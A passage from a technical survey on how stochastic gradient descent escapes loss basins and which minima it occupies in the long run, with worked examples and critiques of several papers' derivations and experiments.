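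A real basin is not quadratic up to its edge, because the loss bends over and reaches a saddle. Xie and colleagues derive a mean exit time for this case. Let h be the curvature at the minimum and hₛ the negative curvature at the saddle, both along the escape direction. In the notation used here, their formula is

E[τ] ≈ (2π/|hₛ|) · exp[(2ΔL/ε) · (u/h + (1 − u)/|hₛ|)],

where u is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path.

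The exponent follows from V = 2∫L′/C dθ. Suppose the noise variance C is h over the lower fraction u of the barrier's height and |hₛ| over the rest. The two parts then contribute 2uΔL/h and 2(1 − u)ΔL/|hₛ| to V. The theory does not determine u.

The switch is necessary because C = |H| cannot hold along the whole path. The curvature changes sign somewhere between the minimum and the saddle, and |H| is zero at that point. The slope is steepest there, so the weights would have to climb without any noise, and the integral for V would be infinite. Actual minibatch noise need not vanish at such a point, but the formula still depends on the noise along a part of the path where C ≈ H gives no usable value.

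The saddle term also limits how far a sharper minimum can lower the exponent. With ΔL = 0.005, ε = 0.001, u = ½ and |hₛ| = 1, the exponent is 10 at h = 1, as in the quadratic example, 7.5 at h = 2, and 5.05 at h = 100. It stays above 5 unless the saddle sharpens too, so exit times fall exponentially with sharpness only over a limited range.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that the weights settle into a local equilibrium long before they leave, and that the noise is weak. They further assume that one most likely path dominates and that it follows an eigenvector of the Hessian. They regard the noise as weak enough when 2ΔL/(εh) is above about 6. For a step size of 0.01 and batches of 128, this requires ΔL/h to exceed 0.00023, and they report that the condition holds well in practice. Ibayashi and Imaizumi object to the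 assumption about the path because a random process is unlikely to move out along a straight line.

### What the tests of sharpness measured

Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes for each setting and estimated the escape rate, which is one over the mean exit time. They began with the Styblinski–Tang function in ten dimensions, a standard test function with known minima and saddles. They then trained networks with ten hidden units on four real datasets, including Avila, and counted an escape once any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value. They reported that the logarithm of the exit time rose linearly with the batch size B, with 1/η and with 1/k, where k is the factor by which they multiplied the sharpness. On the test function, the correlations were above 0.99. The same relations held for logistic regression and a three-layer network on 50,000 random inputs with random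 labels.

The results for B and 1/η agree with small-noise theory in general, since any exponent proportional to 1/ε gives them. Only the result for k concerns curvature, and it is weaker evidence than it appears. To change the sharpness, Xie and colleagues replaced L(θ) with L(√k θ) and shrank the exit region to match. An SGD step on the new loss is

θ → θ − η√k ∇ℓ(√k θ).

Multiplying both sides by √k and writing w = √k θ turns the step into w → w − kη∇ℓ(w), which is an ordinary SGD step on the original loss with step size kη. Escape at sharpness k therefore takes exactly as many steps as escape on the original loss at step size kη. If the logarithm of the exit time is linear in 1/η, it must also be linear in 1/k, apart from small corrections for the unit of time.

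This holds whatever the noise looks like, so the test cannot confirm that C ≈ H. In the Styblinski–Tang experiment, for example, the noise comes from shifting the function by a random amount x. The shift changes the gradient by roughly Hx, so the covariance is closer to H² than to H, yet the test still gave the expected line.

The network experiments also defined exit as leaving a box around the starting point, not crossing the edge of a basin. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know which valleys lay inside the box. With C = H and a box of fixed size, the exponent would not depend on curvature. The exponent depended on k because the box shrank as k grew. Its squared width is proportional to 1/k, and so is r²/ε. A more direct test would start SGD at different minima of one network's loss, measure the curvature and the barrier at each, and compare the exit times at the same η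 and B.

### A square root in the exponent

Ibayashi and Imaizumi tried to do without an escape path and without a local equilibrium. They applied the exit theorem to a quadratic region with C ≈ H and obtained an exponent of roughly

2ΔL/(ε√λmax),

plus or minus an error term. Sharp minima are again easier to leave, but sharpness has a weaker effect than in the quadratic solution. For the fixed-height basin with λmax = 2, the exponent would be 7.1 instead of 5, and the exponential factor about 1,200 instead of 148.

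The square root comes from how the second version of their paper defines the action. It weights the kicks by C^(−1/2), whereas the standard action uses C⁻¹. Their equation for SGD has the noise term √ε C^(1/2) dW, whose covariance is εC. A Gaussian density contains the inverse of its covariance, so the correct weight is C⁻¹. The same error appears in their appendix, which restates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of Hu and colleagues with C^(1/2) in place of the full covariance.

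With C⁻¹ included, their argument gives 2ΔL/(ελmax), which agrees with the exact solution V = |θ − θ*|². Rescaling the weights confirms this without large-deviation theory. Replacing L(θ) with L(√α θ) has the same effect as multiplying the step size by α, so if the exponent is proportional to 1/η, it must also be proportional to 1/α, not 1/√α.

Their error term would also be a problem for real networks. The proof bounds the error by a constant times λmin^(−1/2) − λmax^(−1/2), where λmin is the smallest curvature. For curvatures between 0.01 and 100, that difference is 9.9, while the factor λmax^(−1/2) in the main term is only 0.1. The constant also contains the duration of the lowest-action path, which is infinite if the path starts exactly at the minimum. A quadratic basin with C = H has an exact solution, so the approximation is unnecessary there.

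Ibayashi and Imaizumi measured 100 exits per setting in their experiments on Avila and reported that the exit time depends exponentially on λmax^(−1/2), 1/η, B and the depth ΔL. This does not confirm the square root, because if the sharpness varies by a factor of four, 1/λmax and 1/√λmax have a correlation above 0.99, and a straight line against one will look nearly straight against the other.

The result for depth is harder to explain. They made the minimum deeper by multiplying the loss L by a factor β, and reported that the exit time grew with depth and fell with step size. But an SGD step on βL with step size η is identical to a step on L with step size βη, so a larger β should shorten the exit time just as a larger step size does. The two reported results cannot both be true of plain SGD if multiplying the loss was the only change.

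In the control experiment, exit times under equal noise did not depend on sharpness, which supports the broader claim that the structure of the noise matters. Rescaling the weights changes the exponent under minibatch noise, because the noise grows along with the gradients, but leaves it unchanged under equal noise.

### Noise that shrinks with the loss

The approximation C ≈ H treats the noise near a minimum as constant. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption for the squared loss. For one example, the loss is ℓ = ½(f − y)² and its gradient is (f − y)∇f, so the outer product of the gradient with itself is 2ℓ∇f∇fᵀ, which is proportional to the loss.

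To average this over the training set, they assume that the size of an example's loss is unrelated to its matrix ∇f∇fᵀ. The average then splits into 2L times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. Near a minimum, that second average accounts for the large eigenvalues of the Hessian. The result is

C(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H(θ*).

The noise covariance C is approximately proportional to the Hessian H, and its scale increases with the training loss L. When 2L = 1, the formula reduces to C ≈ H.

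The effect on the exponent is large. Along a direction with curvature h, the formula V = 2∫L′/C dθ becomes

V = (1/h) ∫ L′/L dθ = (1/h) log(Lₛ/L₀),

where L₀ is the loss at the minimum and Lₛ the loss at the saddle. The difference between the two losses no longer determines the exit time. Their ratio does. Since exp(V/ε) is a power of Lₛ/L₀, the exit time follows a power law. Mori and colleagues obtain

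E[τ] ≈ (2π/√(h|hₛ|)) · (Lₛ/L₀)^(1/(εh) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of directions with clearly non-zero curvature. Sharp minima have a larger h and therefore a smaller power. Each additional curved direction lowers the power by ½, so SGD should also prefer minima with few of them. If n exceeds 2(1/(εh) + 1), the power is negative, and they conclude that such a minimum is unstable.

For the earlier barrier of ΔL = 0.005, with h = 1 and ε = 0.001, V/ε is 9.95 if the loss at the minimum is 0.5, almost the same as the 10 obtained from C = H. If the loss at the minimum is 0.05, V/ε is 95. If it is 0.005, V/ε is 693, and no training run could cross the barrier. The three cases differ only in the loss at the minimum, with the same barrier height and curvature.

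SGD cannot escape a minimum where the loss is zero. Every example there has zero error, so every gradient is zero and SGD stays where it is whichever batch it draws. Mori and colleagues point out that formulas with constant noise wrongly predict a positive escape rate even there.

They tested the steps of the argument separately. To check the averaging assumption, they trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They compared the eigenvalues of the exact average with those of the product at the start and after 50 and 500 epochs, and found similar distributions except for extremely small eigenvalues. They also tracked the strength of the noise while training a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, because ∇f was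 still changing. They found the same proportionality for the cross-entropy, which fits the example of the network with 99% confidence, where the loss is about 0.01 and the noise is about 0.01 times the Hessian.

They tested the exit formula by measuring how long SGD took to first reach a chosen loss, rather than to cross a barrier, because it is hard to tell when a network passes a saddle. In linear regression, where the loss has a single minimum and no saddle, the time grew as the predicted power of the loss ratio, and that power changed with the number of weights as predicted.

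They repeated the measurement for a network with ten hidden units, trained on the digits until its loss levelled off at about 0.035. They then restarted it 100 times with batches of 10 and various step sizes. The waiting times again followed power laws. To predict the powers, they used the largest eigenvalue, 95.6, as h. They estimated n at around 10 and found that n = 9 gave a good match. At η = 0.01, these values give a power of about 7, so doubling the target loss multiplies the waiting time by about 120. Choosing n = 10 would lower the power by only ½, so the agreement depends little on this choice.

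These experiments are good evidence that the noise grows with the loss and that this growth controls how long SGD takes to climb the side of a basin. They are weaker evidence about the passage over a saddle, where the formula assumes that the main eigenvectors of the Hessian stay the same throughout the basin and that the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ hardly changes. The proof also treats log L as a sum of separate functions, one for each direction. This isn't exact even in a quadratic basin, because L is such a sum there but log L is not.

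## Which minimum is occupied in the long run

An exit time describes a single basin. With several minima the weights can also return, so the time SGD spends near a minimum depends on how easily they reach it as well as on how long they stay. Suppose there are two minima, and that over some fixed stretch of time the weights pass from minimum 1 to minimum 2 with probability about exp(−V₁₂/η) and back with probability about exp(−V₂₁/η). Here V₁₂ is the least action of any path from 1 to 2. In the long run, crossings in the two directions must balance, so

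(share of time at 1)/(share of time at 2) ≈ exp(−(V₂₁ − V₁₂)/η).

Azizian and colleagues extend this argument to any finite number of minima, holding the batch size B fixed and treating η alone as the noise level. Doubling B doubles every transition cost, so the shares still depend on η/B. Calculating the costs for the noise of one example and dividing them by ε = η/B gives the same result.

### Energies from spanning trees

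Each critical region, meaning a connected set of weights where the gradient is zero, is a point in a graph, and an arrow labelled with its cost runs from every region to every other. In a spanning tree pointing to region i, every region except i has one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows always leads to i. The energy Eᵢ is the lowest total cost of any such tree, and the long-run share of region i is roughly proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η).

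Trees appear because, in a random process that jumps between a finite number of states, the long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all trees pointing to it. Each tree contributes the product of the jump probabilities along its arrows. Here each product is about exp(−total cost/η), so for small η the tree with the lowest total cost dominates the sum.

For example, a single weight might have a loss curve with three valleys in a row, with minimum losses of 1, 0 and 0.5. The hilltop between valleys 1 and 2 has loss 1.5, and the one between valleys 2 and 3 has loss 1. If the noise has variance 1 everywhere and B = 1, a climb adds twice the rise in loss to V, so V₁₂ = 1, V₂₁ = 3, V₂₃ = 2 and V₃₂ = 1. Paths between the outer valleys pass through the middle one, so V₁₃ = 1 + 2 = 3 and V₃₁ = 1 + 3 = 4.

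Three trees point to valley 1. The arrows 2→1 and 3→1 total 7, 2→3 and 3→1 total 6, and 3→2 and 2→1 total 4, so E₁, the smallest total, is 4. The hilltops are critical regions too, but the weights roll off them without any help from noise, so they add nothing to these totals.

| Valley | Loss | Cheapest tree | Energy | Share at η = 0.5 | Share at η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3→2, 2→1 | 4 | 2% | 0.03% |
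| 2 | 0 | 1→2, 3→2 | 2 | 87% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1→2, 2→3 | 3 | 12% | 2% |

Valleys 1 and 3 are equally easy to leave, each requiring a minimum action of 1, but SGD spends about seven times as long in valley 3 because it is easier to reach from valley 2. Raising the first hilltop from 1.5 to 3 increases the action needed to leave valley 1 to 4, twice that for valley 2. The share of time spent in each valley stays the same because entering valley 1 becomes harder by the same amount. A minimum can therefore be the hardest to leave even if SGD spends only 2% of its time there, as it does in valley 1.

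### The four theorems and their assumptions

Azizian and colleagues prove four results about SGD with a small constant step size η. First, η times the logarithm of the ratio of two regions' shares of SGD's time approaches the difference between their energies (the energy rule). Second, for every saddle or maximum there is a minimum that SGD visits exponentially more often. Third, the share of time SGD spends away from all critical regions is at most exp(−c/η) for some positive constant c. Fourth, SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near the region or regions with the lowest energy.

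The theorems require the loss to be smooth and to grow without limit far from the origin. A penalty on large weights can ensure this growth. There must be finitely many critical regions, and the minimum action of a path between any two must be finite. The noise must average to zero, have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and act in every direction at every point.

Minibatch noise in large networks breaks the last condition. The gradients of N examples differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions, so a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 images has no noise in at least 950,001 directions. If the network fits every example perfectly, the noise vanishes in the remaining directions too. SGD then cannot leave that point of zero loss, so there is no single long-run distribution, and where SGD ends up can depend on where it started. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic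 gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, raises both the directions without noise and the vanishing noise at zero loss as objections to standard models of SGD noise.

The theorems are more reliable for small problems with persistent noise. For example, Azizian and colleagues ran SGD on the Himmelblau function, a standard two-variable test function with four minima, four saddles and one maximum. They compared 1,000 samples after 20,000 steps at η = 0.01 with their predicted distribution. They did not test the prediction on a neural network, and they consider estimating the energies in different settings an open problem.

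### Equal noise favours the deepest minimum

When the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction, the energies have a simple form. Reversing a path from region i to region j changes its action by exactly 2(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)/σ², where Lᵢ is the loss at region i. It follows that

Vᵢⱼ + 2Lᵢ/σ² = Vⱼᵢ + 2Lⱼ/σ².

The sum is the same in both directions, so it can serve as the cost of an undirected link between i and j. A tree pointing to i has one outgoing arrow from every region except i. Its total cost is therefore the sum of its undirected costs, minus 2Lⱼ/σ² for every region j other than i. The same undirected tree is cheapest whichever region it points to, which leaves

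Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ² + a constant.

In the three-valley example, σ² = 1 and the constant is 2, so the energies are 4, 2 and 3. SGD occupies the deepest minimum in the long run, and neither curvature nor barrier height affects the energies. Because their theorems need bounded noise, Azizian and colleagues also prove this, up to a small error, for a Gaussian cut off at a large radius.

Equal noise also makes the two round trips in the example, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1, equally likely. Uneven noise can make one direction more likely, and the weights then circulate. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) found such steady flows in a model with uneven noise. The tree formula still holds in this case, but comparing the minima in pairs no longer works.

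Curvature does affect the factor in front of the exponential. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, compared two minima by treating the loss around each as a parabola. For equal noise of variance 1, the ratio is

p₁/p₂ ≈ √(det H₂/det H₁) · exp(2(L₂ − L₁)/ε).

(The exponent in their paper is a quarter of this, which does not match the diffusion they start from.) The square root favours the wider minimum, and the exponential favours the deeper one. As ε falls, depth eventually outweighs width, but in a large network this may require very weak noise. If one minimum is four times as sharp as another in 100 directions, the square root favours the flatter one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. At ε = 0.001, the loss at the sharper minimum must be 0.035 lower to offset that factor.

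A larger ε therefore makes width matter more relative to depth. This agrees with their experiments on images of clothing, in which networks trained with a larger η/B ended with a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue. They did not think the formula applied directly to such training, because it assumes equal noise and exponentially long runs.

If the two losses are equal, the ratio does not depend on ε. Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, concluded that SGD favours flatter minima in the long run at any batch size, and that the batch size affects how quickly it approaches the long-run distribution. In this model, large-batch training ends in sharp minima because it stops before it gets close to that distribution.

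### Noise that follows the curvature can favour flat minima

With two minima, the energy of each is the minimum action needed to leave the other. If C = H and the barrier height is fixed, leaving the flatter minimum takes more action, so the flatter minimum has the lower energy. The earlier pair of valleys had curvatures 1 and 2 and exit exponents 10 and 5, so the exponential factor favours the flat one by about 150 to 1. Halving ε raises this to about 22,000 to 1. If the noise is equal in both valleys, the flat one is favoured by a factor of only √2 at either value of ε.

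Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the same exponential preference in a two-valley model. This preference becomes stronger as the noise weakens, but in their experiments, as in those of Jastrzębski and colleagues, stronger noise led to flatter minima. The long-run distribution alone therefore cannot explain the effect of batch size under this noise model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger noise keeping the weights moving between valleys for longer.

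The noise model of Mori and colleagues, C ≈ 2L·H, makes the noise proportional to the loss as well as to the curvature. If the noise depends only on the loss, with variance σ₁²(L + σ₀²) in every direction, the energy is (2/σ₁²) log(L + σ₀²) plus a constant. The logarithm compresses differences between high losses and stretches those between low ones but keeps their order, so the deepest minimum is still the one occupied in the long run.

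The order of the minima can change when the noise C depends on curvature. Suppose two valleys share a hilltop with loss 1, and C = 2Lh throughout each valley, where h is the curvature at its bottom. The effective barrier to leaving a valley is then (1/h) log(1/L₀), where L₀ is the loss at its minimum.

| | Deep, sharp valley | Shallow, flat valley |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the minimum | 0.01 | 0.1 |
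| Curvature | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of leaving, equal noise (C = 1) | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| Cost of leaving, C = 2Lh | 0.46 | 2.30 |

At ε = 0.1, with equal noise in both valleys, the exponential factor makes the deep valley 6 times as likely to be occupied as the shallow one, but the deep valley is narrower, which reduces the ratio to about 2. With C = 2Lh, the exponential factor alone makes the shallow valley 100 million times as likely to be occupied as the deep one, even though its loss is ten times as high.

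Azizian and colleagues prove a version of this for many weights. Their lower bound on the energy of every other region rises as the curvatures at the chosen minimum fall, and it depends on the depth of that minimum only through a logarithm. If the noise near a minimum is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere, that minimum has the lowest energy even when it is not the deepest.

The result depends on weak noise around the minimum, which can have causes other than low curvature. It also relies on Mori and colleagues' inexact assumption that log L splits into separate functions for each direction. The theorems don't cover minima with exactly zero loss, because the barrier to leaving them is infinite.

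### Breaking ties by curvature

Energies cannot separate minima that have the same energy. Under equal noise this includes all four minima of the Himmelblau function, since each has a loss of zero. Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, propose a rule for such ties. They extend the energy to a function V(θ) of the weights and assume that its lowest points are isolated, with positive curvature in every direction. As η → 0, their theorem gives each of these points a share proportional to

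1/√(det ∇²V).

They take this to explain why SGD prefers flat minima. But ∇²V is the curvature of the energy function, which can differ greatly from the curvature of the loss. Under equal noise, V = 2L/σ², so the rule favours flat minima and agrees with that of Dai and Zhu. If C = H near each minimum, however, V rises as the squared distance from it, so ∇²V is twice the identity matrix whatever the Hessian is. The rule then gives every tied minimum the same share. Jastrzębski and colleagues likewise calculate that, with C = H, the weights spread around a minimum with covariance ε/2 in every direction, whether the minimum is sharp or flat.

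The proof also has a gap. Athreya and colleagues treat the long-run density as exactly proportional to exp(−V/η), but the theorems they rely on determine only the exponential rate. The density at one minimum could therefore be, say, three times as high as this formula implies. When two minima have the same V, a factor of that size decides which one is favored.

For a single weight, the diffusion can be solved exactly. Its long-run density is proportional to (1/C) exp(−V/ε). The proposed rule omits the factor 1/C, which arises because the weight spends less time where the noise is stronger. With this factor, a minimum with curvature h has a share proportional to 1/√(Ch), whereas the rule gives √(C/h). Suppose two tied minima have curvatures 1 and 4, with C = h near each and positive noise in between. The exact shares are 80% for the flat minimum and 20% for the sharp one, while the rule gives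 50% each. Flatness therefore helps break the tie here, but only by a factor that stays fixed as the noise weakens.

The rule also does not cover minima where some curvature is zero. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, studied convex losses whose curvature near the minimum grows like the distance to the power m − 2, with m = 2 for an ordinary quadratic minimum. They proved that SGD settles within a distance of order η^(1/m) of the minimum. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.0001 this distance is about 0.01 for a quadratic minimum and 0.1 for one with m = 4. They did not compare competing minima, but with a single weight and equal noise, these widths imply that the time SGD spends near a minimum with m = 4, relative to an equally deep quadratic one, grows in proportion to η^(−1/4) as η falls.

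Large networks often have connected sets of zero-loss minima instead of isolated ones. Wojtowytsch analysed a simplified model of this case, with noise proportional to the loss but equal in every direction. At a threshold step size, the long-run distribution settles on the set of minima and favours its flatter parts, but by a different measure of flatness than under constant noise. If two directions lead out of the set, with curvatures λ₁ and λ₂, constant noise gives a density proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂). Noise proportional to the loss replaces the square root with the arithmetic-geometric mean, which lies between the ordinary average and the square root of the product. A very flat direction then does much less to offset a sharp one. A point with curvatures 100 and 0.01 is about 15 times less likely than one where both are 1, whereas constant noise makes the two points equally likely.

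### A measure based on Fisher information

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, propose replacing the trace of the Hessian with

S = tr(G⁻¹H),

where G is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling the layers of a network can change H without changing the network's outputs, but G changes along with it and S stays the same. They assume that the noise covariance is proportional to G and derive that the long-run share of a minimum is proportional to √(det G/det H). From this they conclude that SGD prefers minima with small S, and that the preference becomes stronger as η/B falls.

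Their formula does not support the dependence on η/B. The integral over a basin contains a factor (2πη/B)^(d/2), where d is the number of weights, but this factor is the same for every basin and cancels when two basins are compared. In a later corollary they conclude that the preference does not depend on the noise strength, which agrees with the formula but contradicts their earlier statement.

The derivation does not establish a preference for small S either. The integral gives each basin a share proportional to 1/√(det H). To bring in G, the derivation multiplies and divides by √(det G), then drops the divisor as if it were equal at all minima. The paper acknowledges that, in this approximation, a basin's share depends only on H. That leaves the result of Dai and Zhu, which does change when the layers are rescaled.

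Even this result requires equal noise, because the density they use, exp(−BL/η), solves their equation only if G is twice the identity matrix. Near a minimum where the network predicts the training labels with the right frequencies, G ≈ H, so S is the number of weights and cannot rank minima.

In their experiments, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 at η = 0.01 increased the measured S by a factor of about 185 on handwritten digits and about 6 on CIFAR-10. They expect S ∝ η/B in one section and S ∝ B/η in another, and neither follows from the formula for the shares. On the digits, S was also about 500 times the trace of the Hessian at every batch size, so it carried almost no information beyond the trace. This could happen if the constant they add to each entry of G, to avoid dividing by values near zero, was much larger than the entries.

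The digit networks all trained for 20 epochs, so those with batches of 32 made 16 times as many updates as those with batches of 512. In one small-batch run, S was still falling, from 15,232 after 5 epochs to 190 after 20. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of noise with how far training had progressed and cannot test a prediction about the long-run distribution.

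## Whether training lasts long enough for the theory to apply

The long-run distribution describes SGD that runs indefinitely at a constant step size. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, and the step size usually shrinks. The energies of the minima therefore matter in practice only if the weights can cross between basins before training ends.

### The costliest obstacle

Azizian and colleagues followed their work on the long-run distribution with *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, which estimates how many steps τ SGD needs to come close to a global minimum, a point with the lowest loss anywhere. With the batch size fixed, the average is

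E[τ] ≈ exp(A/η),

where A depends on the loss, the noise and the starting point. The paper proves upper and lower bounds that match in the exponent: as η shrinks, η log E[τ] gets as close to A as one likes. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby weights strongly enough.

A loss function of a single weight, with three valleys in a row, shows what determines A. SGD starts in the middle valley, whose bottom has loss 0.06. The global minimum, with loss 0, is to the left, behind a hilltop with loss 0.10. A side valley, whose bottom has loss 0.04, is to the right, behind a hilltop with loss 0.08. The noise variance and B are both 1.

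The left hilltop is 0.04 above the start. But the right hilltop is easier to cross, so SGD usually falls into the side valley first, and from there the left hilltop is 0.06 up. This is the largest climb, and A is twice its height, 0.12. The general formula is a variant of the spanning-tree rule for long-run energies. It starts with the smallest total for arrows that lead both other valleys to the global minimum, which is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. It then subtracts the smallest total for a set with one arrow fewer that keeps the start cut off from the global minimum. Here that set is the arrow into the side valley, with a value of 0.04, so A is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

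The step counts in the table are calculated from the exponents using Kramers' prefactor, with an assumed curvature of 1 at the bottom of each valley and −1 at each hilltop.

| Step size η | Mean steps without the side valley | Mean steps with the side valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17,000 | 140,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 million | 100 million |
| 0.005 | 11 billion | 33 trillion |

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, was trained for 210,000 steps in its first phase. A run of that length would usually reach the example's global minimum at η = 0.02. At η = 0.01, reaching it takes nearly 500 times as long on average for the same loss function.

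The paper tested its formula on a two-variable function with the same arrangement of valleys, using Gaussian noise and 500 runs for each step size. The logarithm of the time rose linearly with 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data almost as well as the best-fitting line (R² of 0.97 against 0.99). The times formed two clusters, roughly matching the runs that went straight to the global minimum and those that fell into the side valley first. The average time can therefore be far longer than the time a direct run takes.

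For neural networks, the obstacles may be small or absent. The paper cites proofs that some networks have no local minima with higher loss than the global minimum, for instance when a hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. In that case A is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially. This would explain how SGD can fit its training data quickly, but it does not mean SGD has sampled the long-run distribution. The time is measured only until SGD first reaches a global minimum, and a wide network may have many, some flat and some sharp.

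### Branching experiments

Yang and colleagues looked for movement between basins in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They ran SGD with η = 0.05 and batches of 50. At successive points in training, they copied the weights and continued training each copy on full batches of 1,000 images. Full-batch descent has no minibatch noise, so each copy should settle in the basin SGD occupied when they made it.

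They measured flatness at the end of each branch as

F = (λ₁λ₂ ⋯ λ₁₀)^(−1/10),

the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Doubling one of these eigenvalues lowers F by about 7%. Branches from early in training ended with low flatness and a relatively high test loss. Later branches ended flatter and with a lower test loss. Averages over 20 SGD runs showed the same trend.

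The researchers judged whether two branches had reached the same solution by comparing their mistakes on the test images. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images both networks misclassify divided by the number at least one misclassifies. If each makes 100 mistakes and they share 80, the similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its mistakes, so this measure doesn't count reordered copies as different solutions.

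Early branches could make quite different mistakes, while late ones all made similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest moment after which every pair of branches exceeds a chosen similarity threshold. Their results depended little on this threshold. In most settings, SGD froze by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Once SGD had frozen, the flatness and test loss of the endpoints changed much less.

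They then varied η from 0.002 to 0.1 and B from 10 to 500, so ε = η/B varied by a factor of 2,500. Each setting had 20 runs from the same initial weights. Stronger noise delayed freezing, even with time measured as the number of steps times η to put all the runs on the same scale. It also spread the final weights of the 20 runs more widely and raised their average flatness.

The benefit for accuracy was slight. Test accuracy varied little in this small task, and the reported improvement was in the best of the 20 runs at each setting. The best score tends to rise when scores are more spread out, even if the average stays the same.

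Some of the rise in flatness also occurs without a change of valley. Under the cross-entropy loss, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the curvature with respect to the log-odds about tenfold, and the network need not cross a barrier to do this. Yang and colleagues observed that flatness kept growing during full-batch descent, and attributed part of this growth to shifts of weight between layers that leave the network's outputs unchanged. They argue that such shifts affect all branches alike and so cannot explain why later branches end flatter.

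The weights can also end up in a different valley without climbing a barrier. Early in training they are still high on the slope, above the ridges that separate the valleys further down, so a small push can send them into a different valley while the loss keeps falling. Kramers' formula describes a long wait near the bottom of a valley followed by a rare climb out. It may apply to the later part of the exploratory phase, once the weights have settled between low barriers, but differences in mistakes cannot show whether the weights climbed over a barrier or were pushed into another valley from above the ridges.

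### A landscape that freezes

Yang and colleagues explain freezing with a model that has two weights, x and y. Progress in training corresponds to increasing y. The coordinate x runs across a landscape that splits into two valleys, one flatter than the other:

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0, and
L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0.

The functions g₁ and g₂ set the positions of the two valley floors, and the curvatures across the valleys are 2/f₁ and 2/f₂. The ratio γ = f₁/f₂ is constant and greater than 1, so the valley at positive x is always flatter. Both valley floors lie ΔL below the ridge at x = 0. As y grows, both valleys become flatter and ΔL increases.

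The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. If y moves slowly enough for the weights to cross back and forth many times, the share of runs in the flat valley is approximately

P = 1/(1 + γ^(−1/2) · exp[−ΔL(f₁ − f₂)/ε]).

The exponent is the difference between the exit exponents of two basins with C = H and a fixed barrier height, so at any fixed y, stronger noise weakens the preference for flatness.

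The factor γ^(−1/2) is slightly wrong, because the derivation treats weights on the ridge as equally likely to fall either way. In the limit of small steps, they fall towards the flat valley √γ times as often, so the factor should be 1/γ. The same assumption overstates the preference under equal noise, giving a share of 67% instead of 59% when γ = 2. Both corrections make uneven noise matter more in the model.

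During training, however, y changes. Crossings are frequent at first, and the shares follow the formula as the landscape changes. When the ridge becomes too high to cross in the time available, the shares stay at their last values. Stronger noise delays this until y is larger, where the difference between the two exit exponents is greater relative to the noise. Yang and colleagues calculate that the final odds of being in the flat valley grow roughly as ε^((γ−1)/2). With γ = 2, quadrupling the noise would double the odds, for example from 4 to 1 (80%) to 8 to 1 (89%). The power is only a rough estimate, because the derivation holds the barrier height constant in one place even though the shares stop changing at a higher barrier when the noise is stronger.

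They simulated the model 2,000 times at each combination of step size and noise strength, starting half the runs in each valley and recording when each run last crossed between valleys. Stronger noise delayed the last crossing and raised the share of runs that ended in the flat valley, as it had in the networks. This agreement shows that freezing can produce the observed effect of η/B. It is weaker evidence that freezing does so in real networks, because the researchers built the model so that the valleys flatten and the ridge rises during training.

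If they are right, which minimum SGD occupies depends on how the basins compare shortly before crossings stop, when the loss is still high and the valleys have not reached their final shape. The long-run distribution at the final step size would then have little bearing on the outcome. A complete prediction would need the exit rates at that earlier stage and how fast the landscape changes.

### Shrinking step sizes

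Lowering the step size during training makes freezing happen earlier. In the earlier single-barrier example, with ΔL = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the exponent 2ΔL/ε was 10. If η falls linearly to zero, the exponent reaches 20 halfway through training. Crossings are then about 22,000 times rarer per unit of time than at the start, so almost all of them would have to happen early in training.

Schedules that lower η in stages can be even more severe. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses a common schedule for image networks that starts at η = 0.1 and divides η by 5 at four points over 200 epochs, ending at 0.00016. At a fixed batch size, every exponent grows 625-fold, so a barrier with an exponent of 2 at the start has one of 1,250 at the end.

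Di Carlo and colleagues also tested how early a network commits to a basin. They trained copies of a network on CIFAR-10 with the same order of examples up to a chosen epoch, then gave each copy its own order. After training, they measured the loss along the straight line between the copies. When the copies split in the first epochs, there was a barrier on this line. The barrier fell rapidly as the split moved later and vanished for splits that were still early in the run.

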